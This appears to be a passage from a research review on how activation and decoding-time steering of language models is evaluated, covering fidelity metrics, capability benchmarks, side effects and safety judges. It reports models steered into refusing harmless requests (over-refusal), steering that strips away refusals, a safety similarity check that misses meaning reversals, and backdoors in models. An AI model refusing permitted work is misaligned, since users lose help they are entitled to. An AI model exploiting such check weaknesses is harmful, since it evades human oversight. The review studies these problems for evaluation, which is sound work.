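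To test whether chance could explain the effect, they pool all $2k$ responses, repeatedly split them at random into two new groups, and recalculate the effect each time. If few random splits give an effect as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't need token probabilities, so it also works for best-of-N and for commercial models that return only text.

In the four-answer example, the test can't detect that policy 1 has lost half of its good answers. An answer from policy 1 is identical to a base answer 41% of the time, the same rate as for two base answers, and the other similarities also occur at the same rates. Comparing steered responses with one another would reveal the loss, because two answers from policy 1 are identical 82% of the time. The loss would matter to a user who asks for ten different opening lines, though not to one who wants a single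 answer.

A statistically significant difference may also be too small to matter. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) point out that a standard test can find different response distributions for two prompts that mean the same thing. They propose a test that allows for the variation caused by irrelevant changes to the prompt, and analyse it for yes-or-no responses. Steering researchers could similarly check whether steering changes the answers more than rewording the question without changing its meaning does.

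Einbinder and colleagues' finding that Controlled Decoding left no response unchanged is weak evidence that steering altered every response. The method resamples every token, so its answers would differ from the base model's even at a steering strength of zero ($\lambda = 0$). If two independent draws agree on each token 97% of the time, they agree on all of a 200-token answer only about once in 440 attempts. Running Controlled Decoding at $\lambda = 0$ would show how much of the difference comes from resampling.

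Counting identical responses is easy, but a changed comma counts as much as a changed recommendation. The share of tokens steered is even easier to measure, since in Eshraghi and colleagues' method it is close to the setting $p$. But it measures how often the method acts rather than its effect on the answer.

### Reversed meanings that embeddings miss

Embedding similarity often reacts to changes in wording and misses changes in meaning, which is the opposite of its purpose. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed safety check that raises an alarm when the similarity between an instruction and its rewritten version falls below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96.

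A different threshold would not have helped much, because similarity ranged from 0.83 to nearly 1 for the altered instructions and from 0.87 to 0.99 for faithful rewrites. The check did worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on changed quantities. For a long sentence about research grants, *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 after changing "may be available" to "may very well be available", but 0.98 after a negation.

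One reason is that people usually change only a word or two to reverse an instruction, but most of the words to restate it. In Frias's data, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct tokens with the original, and full restatements shared about 6%. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) suggests another reason, which is that the usual definition of semantic similarity depends mainly on topic. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" have the same topic.

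When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best embedding models rated the paraphrase as more similar 79% to 90% of the time, so they represent some of the difference. But using one of them in the safety check did not help on new data. Adding word overlap as a second input gave 75% accuracy on one of two separate test sets but 53% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. The datasets are small, with ten pairs in each category, and the deployed check used a different embedding model from the one Einbinder and colleagues used, so the exact error rates may not carry over to steering experiments.

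The weakness probably matters less when steering turns a full answer into a refusal, because most of the words change, than when it changes only a dose, a warning or a "not". An average similarity of 0.95 could come from harmless rewording or from a reversed recommendation in every response. The resampling test has the same problem, because Rauba and colleagues assume that distances between embeddings reflect human judgments of similarity.

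### Estimating divergence from samples

KL divergence doesn't depend on an embedding model, but it is a sum over every possible response, so researchers have to estimate it. The simplest estimator samples responses from the steered model and averages the log probability ratio, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Under policy 2, each good answer contributes −0.22 and each refusal 1.53. A sample of five responses contains no refusals 27% of the time, and the estimate is then almost always negative, although the true divergence is never negative.

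Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce this noise with a standard statistical technique called Rao–Blackwellization. They still sample responses, but at each position they calculate the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the token that the model happened to draw:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<t})\Big)$$

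The result is never negative, is correct on average, and never has a higher variance than the simple estimator. If the four answers in the example were single tokens, one sample would give exactly 0.19. This takes little extra computation because both models already calculate probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

They tested the estimators on GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive film reviews, with 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. The table gives the standard deviation of each estimate by the number of responses per prompt.

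| Estimator | Average estimate | 1 response | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Popular non-negative estimator | 6.28 | 2.54 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The new estimator reaches the same precision with about half as many responses. The non-negative estimator, common in reinforcement learning software, adds a term that contains $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. This ratio becomes very large when the trained model writes something that the base model was far more likely to write. The standard deviations seem to be for averages over all 512 prompts. If so, the simple estimate from one response to one prompt would have a standard deviation of roughly 3.6 nats, so estimating the divergence for a single prompt takes many samples.

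More precise estimates also improved training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the simple estimator and 18 with their own. Training with their estimator produced 76% of the models on the combined frontier of reward and divergence.

Token-level methods and activation steering both provide the next-token probabilities that this estimator needs, though activation steering requires a second pass over the same text with the unsteered model. Best-of-N doesn't provide them, so researchers use the upper bound or the estimator that Beirami and colleagues proposed. Total variation is easier to estimate if the probabilities of whole responses are available. It equals the average of $\max(0,\, 1 - \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the base model's responses, and since each term lies between 0 and 1, a hundred responses give a standard error of at most 0.05.

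The measured divergence also depends on which model writes the prefixes. Entesari and colleagues measured it along the base model's responses, which can miss changes in text that the base model rarely writes. Suppose steering raises the chance of a refusal's opening word from 5% to 95%, which adds 2.65 nats, and then changes the rest of the refusal by another 10 nats. If nothing else changes, the true divergence is 12.15 nats, but measuring along the base model's responses gives only 3.15 nats.

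Because divergence adds up over tokens, a method can also lower its total by giving shorter answers. Dividing by length creates the opposite problem, since a longer answer lowers the average. Those 2.65 nats for choosing to refuse average 0.01 nats per token over a 265-token answer, the same as a barely noticeable change at every token. Researchers therefore need to report the total divergence, the average per token and the response length.

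### What fluency and diversity scores add

Fluency scores detect one kind of damage, broken or repetitive text, and take little compute. They don't measure closeness to the base model, because they don't use its probabilities or its answers. One such score, perplexity under a separate model such as GPT-2, rises when text becomes incoherent. But a stock refusal is very predictable, so a model that refuses everything could score better than one that writes useful answers.

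Diversity can mean variety within one answer or between answers. Entesari and colleagues measure the first by multiplying the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that don't repeat within an answer. Policy 1's score would not drop, even though it has lost one of its two good wordings.

Their results show that diversity and coherence scores can miss large differences in divergence. On the smallest model, AISP and MISVO differed by less than 0.01 on both scores, although AISP's measured divergence was more than six times as high. Eshraghi and colleagues used a penalty that discourages repetition in every steered run, so their repetition scores reflect the combined effect of steering and the penalty. Steering alone might produce more repetition.

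### When closeness is worth having

The usual reason for staying close to the base model is to protect something else, such as the capabilities that Beirami and colleagues want to preserve. Nobody can measure every quality that users care about, and scores may miss a tone that suits anxious patients or a habit of stating uncertainty. Closeness gives these qualities some protection without anyone having to list them. If a developer could measure them all directly, measuring divergence as well would add nothing.

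Closeness can also be valuable when people have already tested or come to rely on the base model. If the base model fails a test 1% of the time and the total variation distance between the base and steered models on those prompts is 0.02, the steered model fails at most 3% of the time. The developer can then rely on much of the earlier testing. This predictability is useful even if the steered answers are no worse.

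Neither reason applies to a harmful response, because steering is meant to change it. Removing responses with total probability $h$ requires a KL divergence of at least $\log(1/(1-h))$ and a total variation of at least $h$. The minimum KL divergence is 0.05 nats for the harmful answer in the example, which has a probability of 5%, and 3.0 nats for a prompt that the base model answers harmfully 95% of the time. A strict limit on divergence for each prompt would therefore block the corrections that matter most, and averaging divergence over all prompts counts them as damage.

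This is a strong reason to report fidelity separately for the base model's safe and unsafe responses, as Einbinder and colleagues do for one dataset. Suppose 84% of the base model's responses are safe. One method leaves the safe responses unchanged and replaces each unsafe one with a safe response that has a similarity of 0.40 to the original. Another leaves the unsafe responses unchanged and lowers the similarity of the safe ones to 0.886. Both methods have an average similarity of 0.904, so the average doesn't distinguish a method that fixes only the unsafe responses from one that only makes the safe ones worse.

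Low similarity to the base model on unsafe responses does not prove that a filter made them safe, so researchers also need to report how many became safe. In Einbinder and colleagues' results on HH-RLHF at $\alpha = 0.05$, the filter left 83% of responses unchanged and altered about 5% of the safe ones. Since 84% of the base responses were safe, a rough calculation shows that the filter must have altered about four-fifths of the unsafe ones. Yet the overall safety rate did not rise, so most of those altered responses seem to have remained unsafe.

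The split should depend on whether the base model's response was safe. Grouping by the steered response would put successful corrections among the safe responses and make them look like unnecessary changes. Splitting by the base response requires one to pair with each steered response. In best-of-N, the first draw can fill this role because it is an ordinary base response. For methods that resample every token, researchers can group prompts by how often the base model answers them safely and compare each group with its resampling baseline.

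Labelling errors put some responses in the wrong group. If 84% of responses are safe and a judge labels 91% of safe and 91% of unsafe responses correctly, about a third of those it labels unsafe are actually safe, and steering should have left them alone.

Successful corrections can differ from the base model's answer in better or worse ways. In one of Einbinder and colleagues' examples, a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. The base model offered advice on planning a heist, and the filtered model gave tips on appraising and collecting jewellery. The new answer is safe and on a related topic, so it might score well on embedding similarity, but it answers a question the user didn't ask. A plain refusal would probably score lower, though it would make it clearer to the user that the model wouldn't help.

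## Whether capability tests detect the damage that steering does

Besides measuring closeness to the base model, many researchers directly test some of the steered model's abilities. They give the model a standard exam with and without steering, and report an unchanged score as evidence that their method does no harm. They usually use MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, as Wolf and colleagues and Anthropic did. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, includes a check that the model keeps its capabilities as one of three standard stages.

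Using MMLU to test capability has clear advantages. It needs no judge, because a program can check which letter the model chose. It has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of a full score is at most 0.4 percentage points. Most models have a published score for comparison. MMLU also takes little compute. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. They ran MMLU for all 500 target concepts, but ran tests that need more compute, covering mathematics, instruction following and jailbreaks, for only 50.

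Multiple-choice exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so a steering method that acts only on suspicious prompts may hardly act during the exam. The answer is a single letter, which doesn't show whether the model can still write a good paragraph. Many evaluation programs also compare only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a model that would refuse the question in words can still score a point.

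### Damage close to the harmful requests

*PatchBench*, published in October 2026, looks for damage near the prompts that a safety method is meant to fix. Its researchers took 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets, removed those that were duplicated, malformed or not clearly harmful, and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. The classifier WildGuard identified 6,380 harmful answers, and a language model ranked them by how harmful they were. The researchers then read the top 200 for each model and kept 50 per model. All 400 cases are therefore harmful requests that the model answered, which matters because a safety method has nothing to repair if the model already refuses.

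For each case, a language model wrote 29 related prompts. Nineteen keep the harmful intent: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with changed punctuation, capitals or spelling. Of the ten harmless prompts, five keep the structure of the original request and five reuse its dangerous words. If the original asked for five ways to make a weapon from household items, a harmless prompt with the same structure might ask for five ways to clean an oven with household items, and one that reuses the word "weapon" might ask which museums display historical weapons.

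The correction score is the percentage of harmful prompts, including the original, that the steered model refuses. The preservation score is the percentage of harmless neighbours that it does not refuse. Each model's scores come from 1,000 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

The researchers tested four methods on one small model from each of four developers. Unconditional steering adds a refusal vector on every prompt, while CAST adds the same vector at the same strength only when its gate opens. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer vary the steering from prompt to prompt. Each cell below gives the correction score, the preservation score and the change in MMLU accuracy in percentage points.

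| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1 / 98.6 / 0 | 32.2 / 99.2 / 0 | 31.2 / 97.1 / 0 | 18.2 / 98.8 / 0 |
| Unconditional | 95.6 / 66.8 / −20.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 / −21.6 | 88.4 / 47.8 / −6.2 | 87.1 / 28.4 / −17.2 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 / −3.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 / −1.2 | 81.5 / 70.8 / −0.1 | 58.5 / 76.8 / −0.5 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 / −2.5 | 77.2 / 96.0 / −11.9 | 88.5 / 65.3 / −5.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 / −4.0 |
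| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 / −4.9 | 73.2 / 95.8 / −10.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 / −2.5 | 65.8 / 94.8 / −10.2 |

On Llama, CAST lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.07 points but preservation by 26.3 points. The model now refused more than a quarter of the harmless neighbours, a side effect that the MMLU score alone would not show.

CAST's gate probably explains the difference. When the refusal vector was always on, Llama lost 6.2 points on MMLU and 49.3 on harmless neighbours. With CAST, those losses were about 1% and 53% as large. If the vector does similar damage whenever it is active, the gate opened on roughly 1% of exam questions but about half of the harmless neighbours. The same calculation for the other three models gives 3% to 17% of exam questions and 22% to 51% of neighbours. MMLU mostly measures how often the gate opens on exam questions, where a developer should expect few mistakes.

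MMLU does detect cruder damage. Unconditional steering lowered MMLU scores by 17 to 22 points on three of the models. On Gemma it also cut preservation from 98.8 to 28.4, so the model refused about seven in ten harmless neighbours. AdaSteer corrected slightly more harmful prompts on Gemma while still letting it answer 86.7% of the harmless ones, so safety didn't require that many refusals.

The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. On Mistral, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer lost 10 to 12 points on MMLU but only about 3 on harmless neighbours. AlphaSteer's harmless training prompts were ordinary instructions, so it may not protect performance on exam questions. Across the twelve results for CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer, larger losses on MMLU went with smaller losses on neighbours (a correlation of about −0.6). Twelve results from four models are too few to establish a general rule,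 but they don't support using MMLU in place of the local test.

### Refusals triggered by wording or by structure

A method can refuse a harmless prompt because it contains a dangerous word or because it is phrased like a harmful request. *PatchBench* scores these two kinds of prompt separately. On Llama, AlphaSteer rarely refused the first kind but often refused the second. Its overall loss across both kinds was 23.3 points, so if nearly all of that came from the second kind, which makes up half the prompts, AlphaSteer refused close to half of the prompts phrased like harmful requests.

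The pattern depends on the model as well as the method. CAST lost more on structure with Llama but more on wording with Gemma. AdaSteer lost a lot on wording with Llama and much less with Mistral and Gemma. Unconditional steering did badly on both structure and wording with Llama and Gemma.

The right repair probably depends on whether a method reacts to dangerous words or to the form of a request. If it reacts to words, a developer could add training prompts that use those words innocently, such as questions from nurses or crime writers. Those prompts would do little for a method that reacts to the phrase "give five ways to", which needs harmless training prompts with the same form. A test that contains only innocent questions with alarming words would also have missed most of AlphaSteer's damage on Llama.

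### How far the local results reach

The harmless neighbours are deliberately hard cases, so how often CAST makes Llama refuse harmless requests in ordinary use depends on how many requests resemble them. If one in a hundred does, the 26.3-point loss adds about one refusal per 380 requests. For an assistant at a computer security firm, where half the requests might resemble them, it would add about one refusal per eight requests.

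The two scores also measure only whether the model refuses, and they depend on how well WildGuard recognises refusals. A steered model that answers a harmless question with nonsense gets full credit for preservation, and one that gives a vague but safe answer to a harmful question gets no credit for correction. The preservation score can therefore miss damage that a knowledge test might catch, which is a reason to report both.

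The language model Mistral Large wrote the neighbours, so they may not match what people ask. A repeat of the evaluation with neighbours from GPT-4o gave the same average ranking of the methods on both scores. But CAST's preservation fell by a further ten points on both Llama and Gemma, so the exact size of a loss depends on which model writes the prompts.

The main comparison used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters in total, AlphaSteer corrected 79.7% of harmful prompts, more than any other method, but preserved only 74.8% of harmless ones. Unconditional steering corrected 62.5% and preserved 94.5%. Correction and preservation conflicted again, but unconditional steering, which did the most damage on the small models, was among the least damaging methods on the large one. A developer therefore can't assume that a ranking from small models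 will hold for larger ones.

The choice of settings may also make the methods look better than they are. The researchers tuned the settings on separate prompts of the same four types, including harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A developer who tuned only against jailbreaks and MMLU would have had no reason to avoid settings that make the model refuse those harmless prompts.

### Passing one set of tests and failing another

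A developer might respond by adding more capability tests. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, examined how well protection on one set of tests carries over to others. He applied contrastive activation addition to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in both directions. He allowed a coefficient $\alpha$ only if it met a limit $\varepsilon$ on the loss in every protected test:

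$$\min_k\ \mathrm{LCB}_{95}\big[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\big] \ge -\varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta A_k$ is the change in accuracy on test $k$, and $\mathrm{LCB}_{95}$ is the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. The protected tests were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a passage). He chose the passing coefficient that changed the behaviour most, then checked it on new questions.

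With a limit of 3 points, 44 of 55 selected settings also met the limit on new questions from the same tests. With a limit of 1 point, only 9 of 24 met it and still changed the behaviour. Noise may account for some of these failures. If steering turns 2% of 1,500 answers from wrong to right and another 2% from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the confidence interval for the change is about 1 point below zero.

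The larger failure was on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, which Raj's 3-point limit did not cover. Settings chosen under that limit lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 10.24 points. He used only 64 problems, so this is a loss of six or seven, and only 14 of the 56 individual results showed a clear decrease. The steered models also became worse at predicting ordinary encyclopedia text. Their perplexity rose by 6.63% on average, and by more when the push was larger relative to the activations.

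One possible reason is that a written solution has more tokens where an error can occur. If steering added a 0.05% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, it would rarely affect a one-letter answer but would introduce a fatal mistake into about 10% of 200-token solutions. This would also fit CREST's unchanged GSM8K score, since CREST stops steering early in the answer.

### Multiple-choice tests and written answers

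Multiple-choice questions are also a common way to check whether steering has produced the intended behaviour. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes them as convenient but unrepresentative of real use, where the effect has to last for a whole response. In Raj's multiple-choice tests, 48 of the 55 settings chosen under the 3-point limit reliably moved the behaviour in the intended direction on new questions. He then had the models write full answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. A language model that was not told which answers came from steered models scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

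| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behaviour that steering both increased and decreased as intended. Steering towards refusal did not increase refusals, and steering against hallucination appeared to increase it. The smaller differences are uncertain because there were 24 prompts per model and the scores were not checked against human ratings.

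When Raj steered Llama 3.1 away from refusal, 7 of the 24 answers had not ended after 4,096 tokens, nor had 5 of 24 when he steered it towards hallucination. Both settings had stayed within the 3-point limit on MMLU and the other two tests. Those tests can't detect this failure because they never require the model to stop writing. Raj excluded the affected prompts before scoring, so the table leaves out the most obvious damage.

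Harabor, Ye and colleagues also warn in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. They tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off, in 16 models, but no single steering intervention removed the backdoor from a whole family of models without breaking them.

Multiple-choice tests can also understate the effects of steering. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares multiple-choice and written answers using published contrastive vectors for two models. The refusal vector greatly increased the choice of refusing options but did not increase refusals in written answers. The sycophancy vector did not increase the choice of sycophantic options but clearly increased sycophancy in written answers. Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector may likewise have changed the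 model more than its multiple-choice score suggested.

Even a test of written answers can miss damage if it uses only one language. Yang and colleagues steered a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a vector made from the difference between average activations. A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 for the intended concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. In English, the vector raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. Averaged across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the concept score rose by the same amount, but relevance fell by 0.61 and fluency by 0.58. In English, a short prompt asking for the concept raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by only 0.11 and fluency by only 0.01.

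### Side effects on other behaviours

A model can keep its knowledge and fluency and still become more biased or more sycophantic. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as SteeringControl, measured such effects with 18 datasets. They tested five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to refuse less, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and measured how much everything else changed:

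$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

The sum covers the $n$ datasets that don't test the steered behaviour, and $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$. Squaring stops gains from cancelling losses, but it also counts an improvement as much as an equal decline. A moderate result can also hide one large change. If one of ten scores changes by 30 points and the rest stay the same, the result is 9.5.

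A reasoning test would barely have detected the damage from steering. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average, whichever behaviour was steered. Scores for moral and political judgments and for social behaviours, such as sycophancy and attempts to prolong the conversation, changed by more than 10 points on Llama 3.1 8B and about 5 on the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour score dropped by 76%.

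The format of the tests may explain part of this gap. Siu and colleagues measured reasoning mainly with multiple-choice questions and social behaviours with written answers. Raj's results suggest that reasoning might have suffered more if the models had had to write out solutions. But format can't explain the whole gap, because the moral and political tests also asked models to choose between options.

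Steering against hallucination had some of the least predictable effects. It moved political answers by as much as 28% to the left on one model and 25% to the right on another. Steering Llama against answers that contradict the supplied text made it easier to jailbreak, more likely to agree with toxic statements and worse at moral questions, even with a gate like CAST's. Steering against bias achieved less than 20% of the possible improvement, yet it changed hallucination rates on two of the models.

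Steering away from refusal made the models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. That experiment removes a safeguard, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer strengthens refusal. Siu and colleagues didn't test steering toward refusal because adding a refusal vector was already known to make models refuse every kind of prompt. *PatchBench* covers steering toward refusal, but measures only refusal.

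By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting whose average KL divergence from the base model exceeded 0.1 nats on ordinary instructions, measured at the first token of the answer. Without this filter, steering had a stronger effect on refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. The filter therefore limited side effects but did not prevent them. A gate usually gave a better trade-off than removing the filter alone, but it did poorly for bias because the bias questions resembled ordinary instructions, so the gate applied steering when it shouldn't have.

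Side effects can be larger than the intended effect. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) studied vectors added during fine-tuning to stop a model from picking up a bad trait from its training data. On all three models, the hallucination vector changed refusal more than it changed hallucination, and made attacks much less successful, though it may mostly have offset damage that the fine-tuning data did to refusals. The sycophancy vector improved at least one safety benchmark and worsened at least one other on every model, so the choice of benchmark could determine whether steering seemed to help or harm.

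Vectors made for harmless purposes can also weaken a model's refusals, as *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports.

Yang and colleagues tried to measure side effects more broadly by averaging eleven measures, including fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, refusal, bias and truthfulness. The average damage generally grew with steering strength, and whenever an activation method produced more of the intended concept than a well-written prompt, it also did more damage. Weak steering sometimes improved other scores, but reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains, so the side effects came from the particular direction and not from disturbing the activations in general.

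The ranking of methods changed with the measure, so the average depends on how much weight each measure gets. Equal weights can also hide a serious failure on one of the eleven measures. If refusal of harmless requests rose by 44% of its possible range and the other ten scores stayed the same, the average would rise by only 0.04.

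## How safety and helpfulness are judged, and how far the judges agree

Unlike knowledge tests, safety and helpfulness tests of written answers have no answer key, so researchers have to choose a scorer, such as a keyword search, a trained classifier, a language model or a person. The choice matters because scorers treat refusals differently, and safety steering produces many refusals.

### What each scorer rewards

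The table below shows how common scorers would rate a model that refuses every request.

| Scorer | What it measures | Result for a model that always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer | Best possible |
| Harm classifier or cost model | How harmful the text is | Close to the best possible |
| Refusal classifier | Share of requests the model declines | Best on harmful prompts, worst on harmless ones |
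| Helpfulness reward model | How strongly people would prefer the response | Usually poor |
| Pairwise win rate | How often a judge prefers the response to a reference answer | Depends on the judge's instructions |
| Judge rating | Whatever quality the instructions describe | Depends on the judge's instructions |
| Over-refusal test | Share of harmless but alarming prompts the model answers | Worst possible |

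*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) used several of these scorers side by side on models trained with different amounts of safety data. One scorer, a harm model trained only on conversations in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers, often rated helpful answers as harmful. It could therefore show a trade-off between safety and helpfulness where none existed.

They also used 50 safe prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", from an early version of XSTest, an over-refusal test by Röttger and colleagues. Models trained on too many safety examples refused such prompts, although standard benchmarks showed no significant loss of capability. Cui and colleagues published another over-refusal benchmark, OR-Bench, in 2025.

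A set of 50 harmless prompts can miss occasional over-refusal. A model that refuses 3% of such prompts would answer all 50 about 22% of the time.

Searching responses for fixed phrases takes fewer resources than using a judge but works poorly. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a keyword detector labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. The detector also missed most soft refusals, which deflect a request without openly declining it.

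### How to count a refusal

Einbinder and colleagues' helpfulness judge penalises refusals, even of criminal requests, and also penalises safe alternatives. If a user asks how to carjack someone, advice on avoiding a carjacking counts as unhelpful. Askell and colleagues' definitions, by contrast, don't penalise refusing a dangerous request. A judge of overall quality might even give the refusal a high score.

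Suppose a test has 80 harmless prompts and 20 harmful ones. Before steering, the model answers every harmless prompt and half of the harmful ones. After steering, it refuses all 20 harmful prompts but also four harmless ones. The table shows the model's helpfulness under three scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance: every refusal is unhelpful | 90% | 76% |
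| Harmless prompts only | 100% | 95% |
| Appropriateness: answer harmless prompts, refuse harmful ones | 90% | 96% |

As safety improves, helpfulness falls steeply under the compliance rule but rises under the appropriateness rule. Only the score for harmless prompts isolates the four needless refusals.

The compliance rule could explain much of the trade-off that Einbinder and colleagues measured. On HH-RLHF, raising their filter's setting $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.85 increased the share of safe responses by 13 percentage points and lowered the share of helpful ones by 8. Corrections that turned harmful answers into refusals could account for the whole loss of helpfulness. On BeaverTails, safety rose by 8.5 points and helpfulness fell by 10, so these corrections could account for most of the loss. These scores therefore can't show whether people with legitimate requests got worse answers.

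*PatchBench* avoids this problem by scoring refusals separately on harmful and harmless prompts, but someone first has to decide which prompts are harmful. For *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to label 300 requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as hiring. Llama labelled 81% of them safe, while Gemma labelled 13% safe and most of the rest "dual-use".

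### Whether the two scores rise and fall together

If safety and helpfulness conflict, one might expect their scores to be negatively correlated. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, found negative correlations and took them as a sign of a potential trade-off. Chittepu and colleagues, however, found positive correlations when they evaluated LARA, their method for calibrating a penalty on harm.

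| Study | Scorers | What they scored | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Two reward models | Phi-2's responses on HH-RLHF | −0.51 |
| Fu and colleagues | Two reward models | Phi-2's responses on SafeRLHF | −0.61 |
| Chittepu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Results from all methods and penalty weights | 0.73 |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Beaver reward and cost models | The same results | 0.13 |

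Fu and colleagues' correlations are based on new responses from Phi-2, a small language model, not on the responses that come with the two datasets. The scores came from two reward models rather than human labels, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The reward models were 73% to 78% accurate.

Any model that answers some harmful requests and refuses others could produce this negative correlation, because its answers would score high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, and its refusals would do the opposite. The correlation therefore doesn't show that steering the model to refuse more harmful requests would make it less helpful with harmless ones.

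Combining results from several methods can hide a trade-off. For example, one method might score 8, 7.5 and 7 for helpfulness and 6, 7 and 8 for harmlessness at three strengths, while a worse method scores 4, 3.5 and 3 for helpfulness and 2, 3 and 4 for harmlessness. The correlation is −1 within each method but 0.83 across all six results. So GPT-4o-mini's correlation of 0.73 doesn't prove that it fails to distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness, though the gap between 0.73 and 0.13 shows that the two sets of scorers measure different things.

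The difference affects the main result for LARA, because only the Beaver ratings of best-of-20 changed clearly with the penalty weight $\lambda$. Chittepu and colleagues recommend the Beaver models for measuring the trade-off because those models score safety and helpfulness separately. They think GPT-4o-mini judges the two together.

However, a low correlation doesn't show that the Beaver scores are accurate, since two sets of random numbers would also be uncorrelated. The Beaver models also resemble the reward and cost models that LARA uses to choose responses. Chittepu and colleagues trained LARA's models on BeaverTails, a dataset from the group that published the Beaver models. If the two pairs of models make similar mistakes, raising $\lambda$ could improve the Beaver scores without making responses safer, and GPT-4o-mini's nearly unchanged scores would be correct.

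GPT-4o-mini's ratings of ARGS also weaken the defence. Its harmlessness ratings improved as $\lambda$ rose, while its helpfulness ratings remained poor, so it can distinguish the two qualities at least some of the time. It may still miss smaller differences between best-of-20 responses, especially on a scale from 1 to 10. Human ratings of those responses at each value of $\lambda$ would help settle which scorer is right.

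### One model as labeller, judge and subject

Einbinder and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both to label their training data and to judge their results, so their filter was trained to avoid text that Llama would label unsafe and then evaluated by the same model. Llama was also one of the three models they steered.

Consistent labelling errors can therefore improve the measured results. For example, under the judge's instructions, any response that contains an explicit slur is unsafe, even if it condemns the word. A filter trained on those labels could raise its safety score by never naming slurs, including when a user asks which words to avoid.

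Using the same value estimates for every steering method makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the safety rates accurate. Errors may also bias the comparison, because a method that follows a flawed score more closely can benefit more from the score's errors.

Llama is also one of the steered models, which is a smaller concern. As a judge, it might score its own writing style higher, but that bias should affect its steered and unsteered answers similarly. The study also steered Mistral and Gemma, and used a separate reward model to check overall quality, though not safety specifically.

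As the main check on the safety labels, Einbinder and colleagues labeled 280 responses themselves and agreed with the Llama judge on 256 of them (91.4%). They had revised the judge's instructions to improve this agreement, so the figure may be too high if the 280 responses resembled those that guided the revisions. They report no similar check for the helpfulness labels.

### How often judges disagree with one another

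A high rate of agreement can mean little when nearly all responses get the same label. Two judges who each label 95% of responses safe at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

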